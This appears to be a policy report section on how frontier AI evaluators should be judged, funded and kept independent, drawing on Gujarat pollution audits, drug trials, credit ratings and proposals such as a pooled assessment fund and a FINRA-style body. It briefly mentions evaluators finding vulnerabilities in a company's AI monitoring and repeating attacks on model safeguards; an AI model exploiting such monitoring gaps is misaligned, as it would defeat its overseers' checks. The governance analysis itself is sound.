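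Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. This goes further than California's SB 53, but a compliance audit checks whether a company followed the rules, and a company can follow weak rules and still release a dangerous model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A clean audit, for example, might give a company a good defence after an accident.

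### What a regulator needs before relying on a finding

A regulator needs to know how the evaluator reached the result, including which version of the model they tested, how they scored it and how many times they tried. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' system cards vary greatly in how they describe outside evaluators' work and often omit details of the methods.

Evaluators also need access that matches the claim they are making. A few days may be enough to show that a safeguard fails, because one successful attack proves it, but showing that it holds takes much longer and requires the version the public will use. Companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risk, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a favourable finding can go out of date within weeks.

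Evaluators should declare their conflicts of interest before a regulator asks, including recent jobs, current job talks and donors' stakes in AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's checklist doesn't specifically cover any of these. A declared conflict need not disqualify a finding, but the regulator can use it to decide where to seek a second opinion.

Finally, someone else must be able to check the result, either another evaluator who repeats the test or the regulator, who could inspect the evidence in confidence. METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed does fairly well on methods, access and conflicts, but fails here because outsiders cannot see much of the evidence behind it. Nobody can repeat every test, so regulators might follow the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

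How strictly a regulator applies these conditions should depend on what it plans to do. It needs less evidence to ask a company for documents than to take a model off the market. In the EU, for example, a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the qualified alert process, but a fine may have to withstand years of litigation. A finding based on secret evidence, with no second opinion, can still be a good reason to question the company.

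### Whether usefulness to companies costs credibility

These conditions can conflict with what a company wants from an evaluator. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in a Yale law journal, observe that companies and others use evaluations simultaneously as marketing, as tools of governance, and as evidence for or against regulation. A company preparing a release wants early, private results detailed enough for its engineers to act on, while a regulator wants results for the finished model that it can compare with those for competing models.

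Companies and regulators largely share an interest in accurate findings, because an evaluator who flatters a company helps neither regulators nor the company's engineers. METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, which gave the company something to fix and everyone else a reason not to take such monitoring for granted. The safety problems that British and American government testers found before release were useful in the same way.

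The conflict is sharper over publication, because a company can benefit from a finding without letting anyone else see it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it used outside assessments partly to increase transparency and build trust. But Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, citing trade secrets.

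The Frontier Model Forum says reviews of a company's methods are most valuable early, when the company can still improve its tests. This is probably right, but an evaluator who has helped design a test will find it harder to tell a regulator later that the test was inadequate.

One solution is for one evaluator to help a company improve its tests and another to report on them to a regulator. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht proposes a related separation between evaluators' technical services and the political debate about where to use them. Evaluators would become more strictly commercial, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation business would hire and direct them. This would make it harder to dismiss a finding as the work of campaigners, but it would require more qualified evaluators than the field seems to have.

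Another solution is to let the same evaluator report to the company first and to the public later. Security researchers commonly give software makers a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it. GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and have clear ways to escalate urgent concerns. This arrangement requires no additional specialists, but the evaluator needs a right to publish that the company cannot veto.

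## Paying assessors: evidence from other industries and proposals for AI

Whoever pays for an evaluation often chooses the evaluator too. Other industries faced this problem long before AI did. Economists have tested one solution in a field experiment with pollution auditors, and studies of drug trials and credit ratings show the usual effects of companies paying for assessments of their own products. Proposals for AI differ on who should provide the money, who should assign the assessors and who could later cut off the funds.

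### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify an auditor who filed a false report. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

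Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator tested an alternative over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
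2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to those of the re-checks.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and re-checks at some of them showed that it was unreliable. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, including 73% that were just below it. In the re-checks, 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

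The new system reduced these false readings by about 80% and pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the economists' research centre, describes the fall in pollution as a 28% cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings.

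The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of plants within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which gave other plants little reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the permitted pollution, compared with fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly above the limit.

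### Which of the four changes mattered

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The result also suggests that better incentives overcame any sympathy the auditors had for their clients. But these auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and an embedded evaluator who spends months inside a frontier AI company may develop a stronger attachment.

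The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, but they have two clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. Audit firms that had recently faced a re-check also seemed to report more accurately at plants still under the old system, presumably because they realised that somebody might check those readings too.

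The parts probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. If the fee were too low, randomly assigned auditors could not afford to take the measurements. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for central payment alone, the part that proposals for AI most often borrow.

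The central fund's money also came from the study's budget, so the experiment did not test a levy on polluters. Gujarat moved closer to such a levy in 2015, when it extended the reforms across the state. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed amount. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules of 2025 also use random selection and bar auditors with ties to a project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a central or pooled fee, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on satisfied clients.

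### Applying the Gujarat package to AI

The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, and a large gap suggests that one of them has cheated or made a mistake. Some AI tests can be re-checked in the same way. For example, a second team can repeat an attack on a model's safeguards and see whether it works. But when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, a bonus for agreeing with the checker would reward conformity.

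Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. This might suit AI well. A fund or regulator could give evaluators a model with a planted flaw and send more work to those who found it.

Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified to take the same measurements. In AI, an expert on biological weapons cannot take over a study of deceptive behaviour, and only two or three organisations are qualified to assess some risks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which certainly applies to frontier AI companies. A regulator could still choose the assessor itself, even if there were too few candidates for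 a lottery.

The largest difference is that Gujarat plants were legally required to let auditors in, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure. Frontier AI companies mostly decide which evaluators to admit, and they gave no documented response to 86% of the significant findings in the Belfer Center's study. Better-paid and more honest evaluators would give governments better information, but the experience in Gujarat suggests that companies would change their behaviour mainly where a regulator was likely to act on that information.

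### Drug studies paid for by manufacturers

Medicine has much more evidence about sponsorship, though most of it comes from comparing studies rather than from experiments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies of a group of products found that the products worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rated the evidence for this figure as low quality. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others.

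The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives the treatment). Cochrane concluded that they had a bias that standard quality assessments could not explain. A sponsor can influence the result of even a well-run trial through its choice of question, such as by comparing a new drug with a weak rival. Companies may also pay for large trials mainly when they already expect a drug to succeed, which would produce some of the same pattern without any bias.

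More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with both industry and other funding. Because successful trials probably attract more citations, both percentages are likely to be higher for these highly cited trials than for trials in general.

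Industry-funded studies do not always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which covers animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits in the research that industry had not funded. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached a conclusion that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 studies without industry funding. A sponsor may affect how researchers describe a result more than the result itself.

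For AI, this evidence supports the UK AI Security Institute's warning about clients who choose which risks to evaluate. A regulator who checked only an evaluator's methods could miss this problem. The size of the effect does not transfer to AI, because nobody has run an equivalent comparison of AI evaluations and a drug trial is more standardised than a test of whether a model deceives people. A ratio of 1.27 is also compatible with much sponsored work being honest. It would justify getting a second opinion on a favourable report that a company had paid for, but not ignoring the report.

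### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

A company that wants to borrow from investors usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, while the investors who rely on the rating pay nothing. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave high ratings to many complex securities that later collapsed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that try to isolate the effect of the fee. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts that banks sell as investments. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades, so some of the agency's staff could evidently see the risk. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors.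 The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake.

The second finding is especially relevant to AI evaluators, because a few companies could supply most of their income. But rating agencies earned fees on thousands of similar securities, and an issuer who disliked one agency's rating could go to another. An AI company that switched evaluators for this reason would attract more attention, because there are so few evaluators.

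Reform has mostly left the payment system in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, made rating agencies charge for their work upfront, so that an issuer could not withhold the fee after seeing a poor rating. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign agencies to some new securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study of the idea. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

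### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute in Boston lets an industry pay for research without controlling it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of exhaust fumes, and split its core costs about equally. Neither would have had much reason to trust research funded by the other alone. A committee of outside scientists selects the studies, and a second committee, which takes no part in the selection, reviews the results and publishes its commentary alongside them. The institute publishes unwelcome findings and takes no position on what the rules should be.

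In the late 1990s the Health Effects Institute had to settle a dispute over evidence that the public could not see. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in the Six Cities study and reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this work when it set limits for fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis instead.

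The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the confidential records. In 2000 the team reported almost the same result, 28% instead of the original 26%. It also tried many other statistical approaches and still found a link between pollution and deaths, though the link was stronger among people with less education. The reanalysis supported a regulation that much of industry had opposed, even though vehicle makers were paying about half of the institute's core costs.

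A government could use the same method for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. A team that neither Anthropic nor METR chose could study the material in confidence and report whether the estimate holds under other reasonable interpretations.

Harvard wanted the reanalysis, however, because it expected its findings to hold up. A frontier AI company has less to gain from having evidence of its own risks re-examined. The reanalysis also took about three years, and an AI company would replace a model several times in that period. An institute with two equal funders could also lose half its money if either withdrew. A government hostile to the research could therefore do as much damage as the industry, which is a concern after what happened to the Commerce Department's testing centre.

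### A pooled AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A company could contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, they calculated that this would be $10 million to $50 million for a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

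The funding looks adequate to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a frontier AI company might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one lasting several months with deeper access might cost $1 million or more. One contribution of $10 million could pay for about ten of the longer audits.

Some AI companies rent most of their computing power instead of building data centres. They have little capital spending, so under this formula they would owe the fund little, however dangerous their models were. Counting rent as well, or charging a share of total computing costs, would solve this.

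The fund would prevent a company from rewarding its own assessor or replacing a harsh one. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The companies could then influence the rules on who qualifies as an assessor, and they share an interest in excluding the harshest. Any company could also stop contributing, because the plan doesn't require it to pay. A legal duty to contribute would remove that risk, as it does for the US board that oversees financial auditors, whose funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers.

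Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety frameworks and might qualify for the fund's money. The plan is still the closest of the AI proposals to the system in Gujarat, because the company under assessment would neither choose nor pay its assessor. It would be closer if the fund also paid to repeat a sample of the assessments.

### Safeguards around auditors whom companies pay

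Brundage and colleagues would prefer that companies stop paying their auditors directly before the industry grows much further, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They do not recommend a specific replacement, because there is so little evidence. In the meantime, companies would still hire, pay and dismiss their auditors, but with added safeguards. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would have to keep their audits strictly separate from consulting work.

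The second rule responds to the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron as a consultant. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Listed companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them.

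Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, an "auditor of auditors". It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, for the same purpose as Gujarat's re-checks. To guard against capture, they would give many of the board's seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, fund it from several sources, and let more than one government appoint and remove its members. The board would make auditors more afraid of being caught, but they would still have an incentive to please their clients.

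The same paper lists insurers among the alternative payers. An insurer would choose and pay the auditor, and it would want an accurate account of the risk because it would lose money on an underpriced policy. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began this way. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

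But a boiler explosion causes limited damage and happens often enough for an insurer to estimate the odds. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would cover, and the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent losses above that limit. Insurers might therefore pay for good audits of common failures, such as data leaks, and neglect the dangers that most worry governments. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably gain if insurers took on this role.

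### The arithmetic of revenue caps

A revenue cap limits the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. If clients supply all the income, a 15% cap requires at least seven of them, since six could provide only 90%. A 10% cap requires at least ten, and if there are only ten, they must all pay the same amount.

Few evaluators could find that many frontier AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are four, and xAI might be a fifth. Chinese developers could add to the number, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a Chinese system before its release. An evaluator with fewer clients has to earn the rest of its income elsewhere:

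| Frontier AI clients | Largest share of income they may supply under a 15% cap | Under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 75% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The cap also favours large evaluators. An evaluator that charged $1 million for a thorough audit would need a total income of at least $6.7 million to stay within 15%, or $10 million to stay within 10%. A new organisation with a single contract would exceed either limit.

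It would also be difficult for several evaluators to fund themselves entirely through fees from frontier AI companies. Even with seven such companies in the market, each evaluator would need all seven as clients, so every company would have to hire every evaluator and pay them similar amounts.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other clients. A bank that wants a chatbot checked would be a fairly harmless source of income. Selling products to AI companies, as Apollo may do with its monitoring software, would keep an evaluator under the cap but create another conflict of interest. Donations can also make up the rest of an evaluator's income, but a cap that applies only to clients would let one donor supply almost all of it, as Coefficient Giving does for Epoch.

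A pooled fund would technically breach any cap on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one payer, because the fund might be its only payer. If five companies contributed equally, each would indirectly supply 20% of the evaluator's income. That matters much less than a direct fee of the same size, since no company could use its share to reward or punish the evaluator. A regulator should therefore apply a strict cap to fees that companies pay directly, and judge a pooled fund by who controls it rather than by how much it pays the evaluator.

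### A FINRA-style body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokerage firms under SEC supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being released in the United States.

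The leading AI companies would fund the proposed body, according to Fortune (2026). The body would run the tests or assign them, so a company could not pick its own examiner. While participation was voluntary, a company could withdraw both its money and its models. Compulsory membership would prevent this, as it does for brokers, who generally cannot deal with the public without joining FINRA.

Hassabis wants a majority of the board to be independent members, including Turing Award winners. Scientific distinction does not guarantee independence, however. Of the three 2018 winners, Geoffrey Hinton spent years at Google and Yann LeCun spent years at Meta. FINRA also requires its public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of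 interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

They compare industry funding with the way issuers pay credit-rating agencies, and suggest dividing the work according to who can safely pay for it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define a safe model. AI companies could pay for testing tools that every evaluator would use. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, perhaps combining a body experienced in classified research, such as RAND, with one that specialises in civil rights, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. This division is sensible because a company that pays for a common tool gains little control over any one result, whereas a company that pays for the standard might lower the pass mark.

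Nguyen and colleagues also want multi-year agreements that tie companies' funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either one. This addresses the problem METR had at Anthropic, where independent funding did not secure access, more directly than any of the other funding plans. The agreements would need penalties, because an evaluator that angered a company could otherwise lose its access and its income at once.

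FINRA oversees thousands of firms, and losing one would usually have little effect on its budget. An AI body with five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, understands the brokerage business but has little experience with dangerous AI capabilities. It is probably in the plan because, according to Fortune, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them.

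The Trump administration took up the idea within days. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, describes plans for an independent regulator with input from industry. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it stalled.

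According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a release from its first day. Congress, rather than the industry, could then cut the agency's budget. The legal scholar Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from finance, that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A FINRA-style body under a politically controlled SEC could be exposed to both industry and political influence, since the companies would fund it and the president's appointees would supervise its decisions.

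### Licensed verification organisations

Another proposal would create a market of private verifiers. A public authority would set the goals and license organisations to check whether AI companies met them. Each company would choose and pay its own verifier. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025 that did not become law, would have let the state's attorney general approve such organisations and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

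Supporters hope that competition will produce better methods than a government could write into law, and that the authority will withdraw the licences of verifiers who do poor work. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that it takes no money from frontier AI companies or other corporations. The verifiers, however, would depend on fees from the companies they checked, and a company could cut off those fees by switching to another verifier.

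This is very close to the system that failed in Gujarat. The state certified its auditors, made them renew their certificates and could strike them off for lying, but the plants chose and paid them. Auditors competed on price and leniency, and the threat of losing their certificates did little to deter them because the regulator rarely checked their readings. Legal protection would give AI companies more reason to seek lenient assessors, since a certificate could save them a lot of money in court.

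The model could still work if the authority adopted the other Gujarat measures. It could assign each company a licensed verifier, fix the fee and have another verifier repeat some of the checks. Verifiers would then compete for more assignments on accuracy, and the authority would still benefit from private expertise.

### Trusts and endowments

A company can also give an overseer a large sum in advance and give up the right to take it back. Facebook, now Meta, did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. The company committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Trustees manage the money and pay the board's members and staff. They can remove a member for misconduct but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes. The board chooses cases from users' appeals and questions that Meta refers to it.

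Meta therefore cannot punish an unwelcome decision by stopping the next payment. But it chose the trustees and the first co-chairs, and a trust that spends its capital eventually needs more money. The board's members know roughly when that will happen. Meta also controls how much influence the board has. It must obey the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its broader recommendations. In January 2025, Meta announced major changes to its moderation policies that the board later criticised as hasty.

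An endowment lasts longer because it spends only the returns on its investments. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes one for a research institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. If the institute spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need about $300 million. The gift would be irrevocable, to separate the funder from the research, and the scholars would choose their own subjects. Wallsten argues that bodies with continuing industry funding drift toward consensus, and that government bodies are politically fragile.

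The institute would study incentives, competition between developers and whether safety frameworks change companies' behaviour. It would not need access to private models, so no AI company could threaten its work by shutting it out. An evaluator with the same endowment could keep operating after angering a company, but it would still need that company's permission to test unreleased models. A company that endowed an evaluator would need to promise access in the same deed, in terms a court could enforce.

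If the gift were shares in a frontier AI company, a report that damaged the company would also reduce the evaluator's endowment. Trustees could prevent this by selling the shares before the evaluator began work, if they were free to sell.
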